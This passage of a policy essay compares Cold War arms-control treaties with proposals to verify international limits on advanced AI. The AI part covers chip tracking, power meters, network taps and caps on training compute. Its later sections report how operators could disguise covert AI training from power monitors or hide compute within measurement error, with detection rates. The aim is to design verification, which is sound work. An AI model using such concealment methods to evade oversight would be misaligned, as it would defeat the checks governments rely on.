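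The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, the capacity of about 760 H200s, to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company that qualifies for an exemption.

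The same rule formally cancelled most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had not enforced. The cancelled parts included a control on the weights of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training.

| What a Chinese company wants | American rule in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell chips | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia H200 or AMD MI325X | Case by case, with the conditions above |
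| Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 | Allowed |
| Rented capacity abroad above 12 million TPP | The chip supplier needs a licence |

These rules are hard to reconcile. A company with a licence could own 75,000 H200s in China, but the supplier of a foreign data centre would need permission before the same company could rent 1,000 in that data centre. A defender of the rental rule could reply that a rented chip in Malaysia might be a Blackwell, and that BIS can examine each case.

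### Does a carve-out count as a third option?

One view is that these exceptions do not amount to agreements, because the other side has promised nothing. Each was a decision by Washington or its allies, and Washington could reverse it. It did so with Soviet exceptions in 1980, with the H20 in April 2025 and with much rented computing power in November 2026. The missile defence treaty required six months' notice before either side could leave, whereas the rule on rented computing power took effect on the day BIS published it. A government that expects such reversals will hesitate to let its industry depend on the goods, which gives Beijing a good reason to hold chips in Hong Kong and pay for its own. The H200 sales also did not limit what either country could build.

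The opposite answer is that a third option requires only that both rivals prefer it and can keep it, not that they sign an agreement. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958–61 was not a treaty either. CoCom's exceptions grew for a decade because sellers and buyers both gained from them. An H200 officially enters mainland China only if Washington issues an export licence and Beijing an import licence, so both governments consent to each delivery. A government can also grant an exception more easily if it knows it can withdraw it later, which was Osgood's reason for starting with small, reversible steps.

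The second answer is right about trade in computers, since the United States and China both preferred some to none from the 1970s and kept it going through several changes of policy. It is wrong about the AI race, because a licence to buy chips leaves both sides free to build AI systems as fast as they can. NSDD-189 and the encryption rules came out of bargaining between Washington and American universities and companies, and no rival was a party to the outcome. They show that a government usually has options between total denial and free trade, but not that two rivals can agree on one.

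Washington could make the H200 exception more like an agreement by asking for something in return, such as the right to count the chips after delivery. The January rule requires security procedures from the Chinese buyer but nothing from the Chinese government.

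## Agreements that were refused, broken or allowed to lapse

A promise from Beijing would not settle the matter either, because governments refuse promises, break them and walk away from them. A list of signed treaties, such as the Antarctic Treaty, the 1963 test ban and the INF Treaty, cannot show why governments signed, because a condition that is as common in failures as in successes explains neither. The Cuban missile crisis came before the test ban, but that alone does not show that a bad scare helps, since the U-2 affair and the Berlin crisis came shortly before the testing moratorium collapsed. Satellites could count missile silos when SALT I succeeded, and they were even better when the talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

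### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about nine of them. Truman's delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up in return for international control of atomic energy.

Most of the scheme came from a report that Acheson and Lilienthal had overseen that spring, and much of the thinking was Oppenheimer's. They started from the problem that the same enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb. An inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to watch for small diversions and guess at the owner's intentions. The plan would therefore forbid nations to run such plants. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, and license harmless work to national laboratories. Inspectors would then only need to find out whether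 an unauthorised plant existed, because its existence would itself be a violation.

Baruch added swift and certain punishment for violators, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. Acheson thought this almost certain to bring a Soviet refusal. The provision would also have made little difference, since punishing a great power would have meant war however the Council voted. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working, and Baruch gave no date for this.

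Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Only the Americans had a stock to destroy, so they would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building bombs. In 1947 Moscow accepted periodic inspection of declared plants but still refused international ownership.

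Neither government seems to have expected agreement. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should keep its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm, and the Americans set off two atomic bombs at Bikini that month. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946. Five days later the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union later vetoed the plan in the Security Council.

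Stalin had a good reason to refuse any version. Even after dismantling its bombs, the United States would still have known how to build them, while the Soviets would have had foreign inspectors on their territory and no tested design. A milder offer might have shown whether he would accept any agreement, but Washington did not make one.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments had much less trouble agreeing on biological weapons. Nixon renounced them unilaterally in November 1969, because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It prohibits making or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The legality of a tank of anthrax therefore depends on its purpose, and vaccine factories and weapons factories use similar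 fermenters. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

Within about two years the Soviet leadership was expanding its weapons programme behind a nominally civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that Biopreparat employed some 30,000 people at its height, and the whole effort, including military laboratories, about 60,000. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days of wartime production. Alibek later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former sites in December 1991.

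In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. The decisive information came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts described the work as defensive. Boris Yeltsin admitted the biological weapons programme in 1992. Russia promised that September to open its sites, but never let foreigners into the military ones.

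Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet biological weapons programme without help. The 1991 visitors knew what to look for from the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, and still could not settle the matter during their visit. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

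### The end of the missile defence treaty

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the treaty ended the following June. His administration wanted a nationwide defence, which the treaty prohibited, against the few missiles that North Korea or Iran might one day launch. Perkovich notes in *No Losers* that Russia was complying at the time. The Soviet Union had earlier violated the treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but later corrected this.

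The day after the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect, Russia renounced START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as his answer to American missile defences, though he might have built them anyway. Many American advocates of missile defence deny that such defences drive Russian decisions. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, points out that Washington and Moscow signed a treaty reducing their strategic forces soon after Bush announced the withdrawal.

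### The end of the INF Treaty

Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped in May 2001, when the treaty's thirteen-year inspection period ended. According to American intelligence, Russia began developing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The treaty let a country test a missile from a fixed launcher to ranges beyond 500 km if the missile was meant for use at sea or in the air. Russia tested the 9M729 that way, then fired it from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile of forbidden range.

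In 2014, after at least a year of private meetings, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It convened the treaty's compliance commission two years later. Russia denied the charge, said the missile's range was 480 km and complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 and tested a land-based cruise missile sixteen days later.

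Both governments also resented that the INF Treaty bound nobody else. Putin complained in 2007 that several of Russia's neighbours were acquiring the missiles it banned. That October, Moscow and Washington jointly invited other countries to join, but none did. By 2019 American officials were more worried about China, most of whose missiles the treaty would have banned. Perkovich suggests that when a party cheats after the military balance shifts against it, the parties may be able to fix the underlying problem by adjusting the limits. Such a shift may explain why Russia cheated, but the treaty allowed Russia to withdraw openly.

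### New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites cannot count the warheads on a missile, so inspectors checked the front ends of missiles against each side's declarations.

Inspection visits under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 Putin suspended the treaty, complaining that Washington wanted to inspect Russian bomber bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. He said Russia would stay within the treaty's limits, and in September 2025 he offered to keep to them for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the U.S. government never formally replied. The treaty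 expired on 5 February 2026.

American officials gave several reasons for letting New START lapse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States might soon face two nuclear equals, Russia and China, and the treaty covered only Russia. It also left out Russia's large stock of shorter-range weapons. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, another paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, adds that Putin's offer did not mention inspections. Schneider thinks Russia has probably loaded extra warheads already. His main reason is that nobody has been able to carry out inspections since 2020, which shows that Russia could have loaded them but not that it did.

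Both countries can now add warheads to missiles they already have. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60%. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the American land-based force could at most double, from 400 warheads to 800, and that this would be slow and expensive. Schneider cites a much more optimistic Congressional Budget Office estimate of $100 million to bring American strategic forces to 3,500 warheads. Within days of the treaty's expiry, the US Navy began putting more missiles on some submarines, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that month that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did.

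China refuses to negotiate nuclear reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and did not mention arms reduction talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

### The sceptics' case

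Colin Gray, who advised the Reagan administration, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail. He reasoned that governments buy weapons because they want things their rivals will not concede. Limits are worth having between hostile governments, but their hostility makes them unwilling to accept limits that matter. When hostility fades, they can reach agreements but hardly need them. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) notes that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control treaties with Britain or France.

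Dodge adds that the treaties governments do sign bind only the honest side. In a democracy, legislators, reporters and budget hearings make secret violations very hard, but an autocrat faces no such obstacles. Democratic leaders also hesitate to expose a rival's cheating, because doing so would mean admitting that their own treaty had failed. Dodge argues that better inspection cannot overcome this reluctance, and his best example is Germany between the world wars. The Allies had almost unlimited access to the country for several years but did not stop its violations, because they lacked the will to enforce the terms. The battleship *Bismarck*, officially 35,000 tons, displaced 41,700. The British Admiralty resisted its own intelligence service's estimates and recognised the full size of the error only after the ship had sunk.

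In Coe and Vaynman's model, such reluctance makes cheating much harder to deter. In the earlier example, the monitor had to detect at least 38% of failed attempts to arm, assuming it always ended the deal when it caught one. If it ended the deal only half the time, it would have to detect about 77%. If it did so less than 38% of the time, even perfect detection would not deter cheating. The six years between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983 and the Soviet admission in 1989 suggest that this is a real danger.

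### How well the sceptics' case fits the record

The INF Treaty supports Gray's argument. Talks failed when relations were bad and succeeded after Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. The Antarctic Treaty also fits it, since neither superpower much wanted bases there. But Nixon signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, while Soviet weapons were helping to kill Americans. The ABM Treaty then remained in force through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis years of the early 1980s. American, Soviet and British leaders also kept to the 1963 test ban throughout these years.

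Trachtenberg argues that the ABM Treaty was a bad bargain, because the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American ones came after it. But that build-up relied heavily on MIRVs, which the Americans had started deploying in 1970, before the Soviets. SALT I did not limit MIRVs, so both sides competed in them even as the agreements restrained the weapons they covered.

Gray also assumes that rivals cannot both gain from a limit on weapons they value. But *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that governments may value the same treaty over different periods. One may want an immediate halt to a programme it is losing, while the other may want to save money over a decade.

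The evidence for Dodge's claim about cheating is stronger. The Soviet germ programme and the 9M729 missile both fit it, and even Perkovich, who supports arms control, agrees that governments without a free press or competing parties may find cheating less risky. An American case also supports the claim. CIA officers kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin after Nixon had ordered its destruction, and a Senate committee exposed them in 1975. That violation was tiny and came out within a few years, whereas the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted two decades.

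But Dodge chooses her cases for their violations, so they cannot show how often closed states comply. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty, with American inspectors watching. Iraq had stopped its weapons programmes even while it obstructed inspectors. Open societies can also end a limit by withdrawing from it. Besides the ABM Treaty, Perkovich cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which Trump abandoned although Iran was complying. Withdrawal is lawful and gives the other side warning, so it is less dangerous than secret cheating. But a rival that made concessions in return for a limit loses that limit, and has less reason to make concessions again.

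### What the failures lacked

| Case | Did both sides want the limit? | Could each check it by means the other accepted? | Countries outside it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | No | None had the bomb | Refused |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes, from abroad | China and France, with small arsenals | Kept |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Moscow did not | No | Not decisive | Broken |
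| ABM Treaty, to 2001 | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Not decisive | Kept, with one major violation |
| ABM Treaty, 2001–02 | Washington did not | Yes | North Korea and Iran | Ended |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2001 | Yes | Yes, with inspectors | Not yet decisive | Kept |
| INF Treaty, after 2001 | Doubtful | Only from abroad | China and several others | Broken, then ended |
| New START, 2023–26 | Washington did not in the end | Only in part | China | Expired |

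The agreements held while both governments wanted the limit, and failed when one of them did not. This explanation is partly circular, since the best evidence that a government no longer wants a limit is often that it breaks or leaves the agreement. Whether compliance could be checked is easier to judge independently, and most of the failures lacked checks that both sides accepted. But the ABM Treaty ended even though each side could see that the other was complying. The INF Treaty is the most useful comparison because the countries and the rules stayed the same, and the cheating began only after the inspectors left. Russia's leaders and its neighbours' missiles were also changing, however, so the loss of inspections may not have been the main cause.

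For all three treaties that lapsed, one or both parties pointed to a country that the limits did not bind. The 1963 test ban lasted without China and France because they were too weak to upset the balance between the superpowers. Washington and Moscow discussed amending the ABM Treaty for years and tried to add countries to the INF Treaty, both without success.

The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis has proposed a limit that would include China, the most important outsider. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) suggests that the United States, Russia and China each promise to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Satellites could count them, so no inspectors would be necessary. By his figures the United States had 659 and Russia 540 in September 2022, and China has about 492, or 642 if it fills all its silos. But the American figure is old, and it would rise to 715,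 above the cap, if the Navy reopened and loaded all 56 submarine launch tubes that it closed under New START. The cap would also leave China free to put more warheads on each missile. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), in the December issue of Arms Control Today, reported that the three governments had not begun any negotiations.

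## Could limits on advanced AI be checked?

Satellites could check Lewis's proposed cap on missiles, but they could not find an advanced AI model, which is a file of numbers that fits on a portable disk. As with missiles and nuclear tests, whether rivals could check limits on AI depends on whether outsiders can see what is being limited, how quickly cheating would give an advantage, whether a government can prove compliance without exposing secrets, and whether anyone can tell military from civilian use. The answers differ for chips, data centres, training runs and the uses of finished models.

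### What governments could limit

Advanced chips come from very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines, three companies make the high-speed memory, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, though it assesses only technical feasibility. Chinese factories also make AI chips, so Beijing would have to open them to inspectors.

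Large data centres are visible from space, and inspectors can visit them and count the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible now but the strictest audits as not yet possible, since these would add surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. Auditors can also inspect a site from abroad by directing a video tour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising such tours on exported chips before relying on them in a wider agreement.

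A limit on training would cap the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to feed data through a model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, the weights. The total is a rough guide to how capable, and perhaps how dangerous, the model will be. The cap would apply to both civilian and military models, so inspectors would not need to decide what a model is for. That avoids the problem that led Vaynman and Volpe to expect almost no agreements on AI, but each country would also have to give up civilian benefits.

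Rules on use are the hardest to check, because the same model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and inspectors could tell which only from users' requests. Tests before release are easier to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test how far a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would need to know that the tested model was the one in use, and the developer would need to know that inspectors could not copy the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running the tests in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, but they may not withstand an attack by a government.

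### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did the operator produce its declared models the way it says it did? Do those models have the required properties? Did known data centres do any undeclared work? Does anyone have a hidden data centre? They propose six largely independent ways to answer these questions, so that a cheater would have to defeat them all.

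| Layer | How it would work | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Basic versions on sale; versions that could resist a government only proposed |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Designs |
| Power meters and other sensors | Outside instruments estimate how much the chips compute, and trusted computers re-run samples | Prototype sensors; trusted computers only proposed |
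| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | In use in other fields |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | In use in other fields |
| National intelligence | Agencies recruit sources, intercept messages and enter networks | In use |

The methods that already exist depend on people, and nobody can say in advance how well they would work. The Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands and ran for about fifteen years before the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected. Paying whistleblowers might help. The American securities regulator gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). An engineer who reported a secret state project would risk much more than a job, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

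Scher and Thiergart also separate the methods that are ready from those that are not. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. A chip could instead prove roughly where it is by how fast it answers servers at known places, but anyone who extracted its secret key could fake the location. One of their more practical ideas is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. This would require physical access but only small changes to existing equipment. They thought most of the other methods would take years of research.

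*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) specifies a network device that nobody has yet built. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of all the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal it. The inspectors would keep only the hashes. If they later asked about a particular hour, the operator, who would keep the data, would have to send data that matched the hash to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspectors. A glass splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors received.

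Like the X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory, the device would give inspectors the answer they need and little else. It also wouldn't require a processor that both sides trust, which is useful because no existing technique can fully rule out hidden changes inside a chip. But it would only stop an operator from sending out the results of secret work, so a government could still train a model in secret if it kept the model inside the building.

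### Power meters on trial

The hardware trials of 2026 mostly measured electricity, because an operator can falsify its own software's reports but not the readings of a meter on the cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. Using only these traces, a classifier could tell training from inference (running a finished model) and from other computing with 97% accuracy. Training is recognizable because the chip's power draw dips briefly at the end of each cycle, when it updates the weights.

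Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The classifier still caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had never seen the disguise before. The fourth changed only a small part of the model and mixed the updates with long stretches of inference. The classifier caught it 48 to 88% of the time, and at least 98% once they added a rule to look for the dip. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

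That classifier had to learn from examples of cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid inside inference on an H200, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them by responding only when many chips raise the alarm together, since a large training run uses thousands at once, but nobody has tested this.

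A worse weakness of Kimpson's monitor is that inspectors must first record the operator's permitted work, and an operator could train a model during the recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings, the monitor no longer detected one kind of hidden training at all, and it raised no extra alarms to warn the inspectors.

Estimating how much a chip computes is harder than recognising training. The energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose the declared work fills a share $h$ of the machine's capacity. Inspectors know only that an honest operation costs between $r_{lo}$ and $r_{hi}$ units of energy, and a secret one costs at least $r_{cov}$. Leaving out a smaller term for overheads such as cooling, the power reading cannot rule out secret work equal to a share

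$$\beta = h\,\frac{r_{hi}-r_{lo}}{r_{cov}}$$

of the machine's capacity, as long as that much fits in the time the declared work leaves free. With invented figures of $h$ = 0.5, $r_{lo}$ = 0.6, $r_{hi}$ = 1 and $r_{cov}$ = 0.5, the operator could hide 40% of capacity by doing its declared work cheaply and spending the saved energy in secret.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these costs on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, secret work could reach 116% of the machine's declared capacity ($\beta$ = 1.16), because it can use a faster number format. A concrete schedule they devised hid at least 41%. If inspectors could re-run the declared work under known operating conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

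The same three researchers got better results on a simpler question, whether a site is training AI at all. Thousands of chips training together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), one meter on the supply could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of eight disguises varied the work in each cycle. It went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a full day the meter caught at least 87% of the runs, and the disguise raised the compute needed by 93 to 267%. The researchers have not tested the method at a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also cause false alarms.

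So meters suit a rule that a certain site must not train models much better than a rule about how much it may train.

### A cap on training compute

Published proposals set the cap between $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP. The lowest figure comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The table shows what a cheater would need, based on Nvidia's H100, which has about the same processing speed as the H200. The H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak, and the table assumes that training achieves 40% of this.

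| Hidden H100s | Power draw | Time to $10^{24}$ | Time to $10^{25}$ | Time to $10^{27}$ | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
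| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days | A very large site with heavy power lines |

To break the highest cap within a year, a cheater would need something like the last row of the table. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 with servers and switches. Hiding them on the seabed would be possible but very awkward, partly because technicians often have to reseat or clean connections by hand. One Meta training run on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or a disguised factory more likely. They note that satellites would be most likely to reveal an underwater site during construction and maintenance, when governments could also track the cable-laying ships.

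Satellites are still good at finding a site of 10,000 chips if its operator isn't hiding it. The building would be about 2,000 square metres, and its cooling towers would stand out because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have one. A classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. But a cheater could put the chips inside a large factory that already has cooling towers. Electricity records would only narrow the search, because the world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, as well as cryptocurrency mines and other plants that draw power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

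Counting chips can help show whether the search for buildings has missed any. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it cannot identify. It has matched only 15% of all the chips to particular buildings, though it looked only for large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a determined effort would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. One owner with 200,000 H100s could reach $10^{27}$ operations in under five months. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than Epoch AI does, but counting chips alone would not confirm compliance with even the loosest cap.

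Declared data centres are easier to check. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run of $10^{27}$ operations would take about 694 million of them. If the operator could account for more than a fifth of the year's chip-hours, there would be no room for such a run. To rule out a run of $10^{25}$ operations, which takes only 7 million chip-hours, the operator would have to account for over 99%. Power meters are not precise enough for that. Even the lowest error in Kimpson and colleagues' A100 measurements, 5.9%, would leave room on this site for nearly $2\times10^{26}$ operations a year.

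Inspectors could do much better by re-running a random sample of records. If the operator disguised a $10^{25}$ run by filing false records, about 0.8% of the year's records would be false, and re-running 380 would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one. Kennedy's seven inspections a year would have given much worse odds of finding a single hidden nuclear test. But inspectors would need a computer cluster that both countries trusted not to leak the operator's work, and neither has built one.

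Cheating could also succeed quickly. With 10,000 hidden chips, a training run of $10^{25}$ operations would end within a month, perhaps before two governments had agreed on where to send inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found that even when detection is certain, it does not deter an attempt that can succeed fast enough. The best chance to catch a cheater is therefore while it is collecting chips and building the site, which takes longer.

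### Software, algorithms and scattered hardware

Anyone with a trained model's weights can copy it. Gargiulo and Kulp could test seventeen models because the developers had published the weights. Nuclear weapons have no close equivalent, since a country that steals a design still needs plutonium. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should keep the weights of dangerous models inside closely guarded data centres and monitor their use there. That could work for future models, but inspectors cannot recall weights that are already public.

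Scattered hardware weakens the cap because a cheater might link many small sites over the internet and train on all of them at once. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, and perhaps monitoring even sites with a few thousand chips. This solves part of the problem, but it does not help with chips that nobody can trace or with ordinary graphics cards, which proposals usually leave out.

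The hardest objection is that algorithms improve. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, governments must lower the cap tenfold, and a cheater needs only a tenth as many hidden chips. After two or three such improvements, satellites would almost certainly miss a site they would almost certainly have found before. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the cap falls, the search for hidden chips will fail well before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones.

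Scher's answer is to restrict research on better algorithms as well, which would be much harder to check. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that about half the innovations in two leading models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used fewer than eight H100 chips. But Scher points out that many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, and that only some thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the field. Scher guesses that if governments made such research a crime, the effort would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level.

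Scher lists 28 ways to check, including AI systems that review companies' code, sting operations and resident auditors like those American regulators have stationed at nuclear power plants since 1978. Several of these would show rivals how a country's leading companies work, the kind of exposure that made governments refuse inspectors throughout the Cold War. Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect, and a copy of a program is far harder to find than a scientist. Restricting research might slow progress, but inspectors could not be confident that a rival had stopped.

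### Criticism of the nuclear analogy

Some critics doubt that the Cold War record applies to AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear checks rested on physical measurements that experts on both sides could confirm. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. No instrument can show whether a model is dangerous, and research on models' inner workings has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

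That is true of what a model can do, but not of the computing that produced it. Chips, power and heat are physical, and the trials of 2026 measured them. These measurements show how much computing a country does, but better algorithms keep changing what that amount of computing can achieve. Neutron detectors did not have this problem, because an SS-20 missile gave off the same neutrons every year.

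*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Their recurring objections to the comparison are that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, that it changes much faster than institutions can, and that governments do not agree on its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that it provides concepts such as deterrence and stability, and that officials can use it to avoid repeating mistakes like the Baruch Plan and to remember that governments once seriously discussed very ambitious controls. These are good reasons to read the history, but not evidence that inspectors could check an AI agreement.

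The strongest such argument in Hatz's review comes from an earlier paper by Mauricio Baker, who thought governments could make the problem about as manageable as it had been with nuclear weapons if they focused on chips and developed the methods early. Developing them early looks difficult, since at the end of 2026 the most relevant instruments were still running on single chips.

Inspectors can check an AI operator's work by re-running a sample of it on a trusted computer and comparing the results, whereas nobody could repeat a Soviet bomb test to see whether Moscow had reported it correctly. The results may not match exactly, because the same program can give slightly different outputs, and researchers are still working on how much difference to allow.

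### How an agreement would end

A cap on compute would need rules for loosening it, because its supporters want the benefits of AI once the dangers are under control. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for models in earlier treaties, including the ABM Treaty, START and the Washington Naval Treaty. None of them set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty, and their exit terms mainly cover individual countries that want to leave.

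Each possible condition for loosening the cap has a flaw. A fixed date is easy to check, but companies would prepare to resume at full speed on that day. If the cap rose after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it in place could cause one. A panel of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might not accept its verdict. Finke therefore recommends a cap of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. If governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

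Finke would let a country leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He worries that a country outside the agreement could suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and builders have completed a large AI data centre in as little as about four months. If there were no such country, he would not include a right to withdraw. Four months is fairly short notice compared with the six months required by the ABM Treaty and the two years required by the Washington Naval Treaty.

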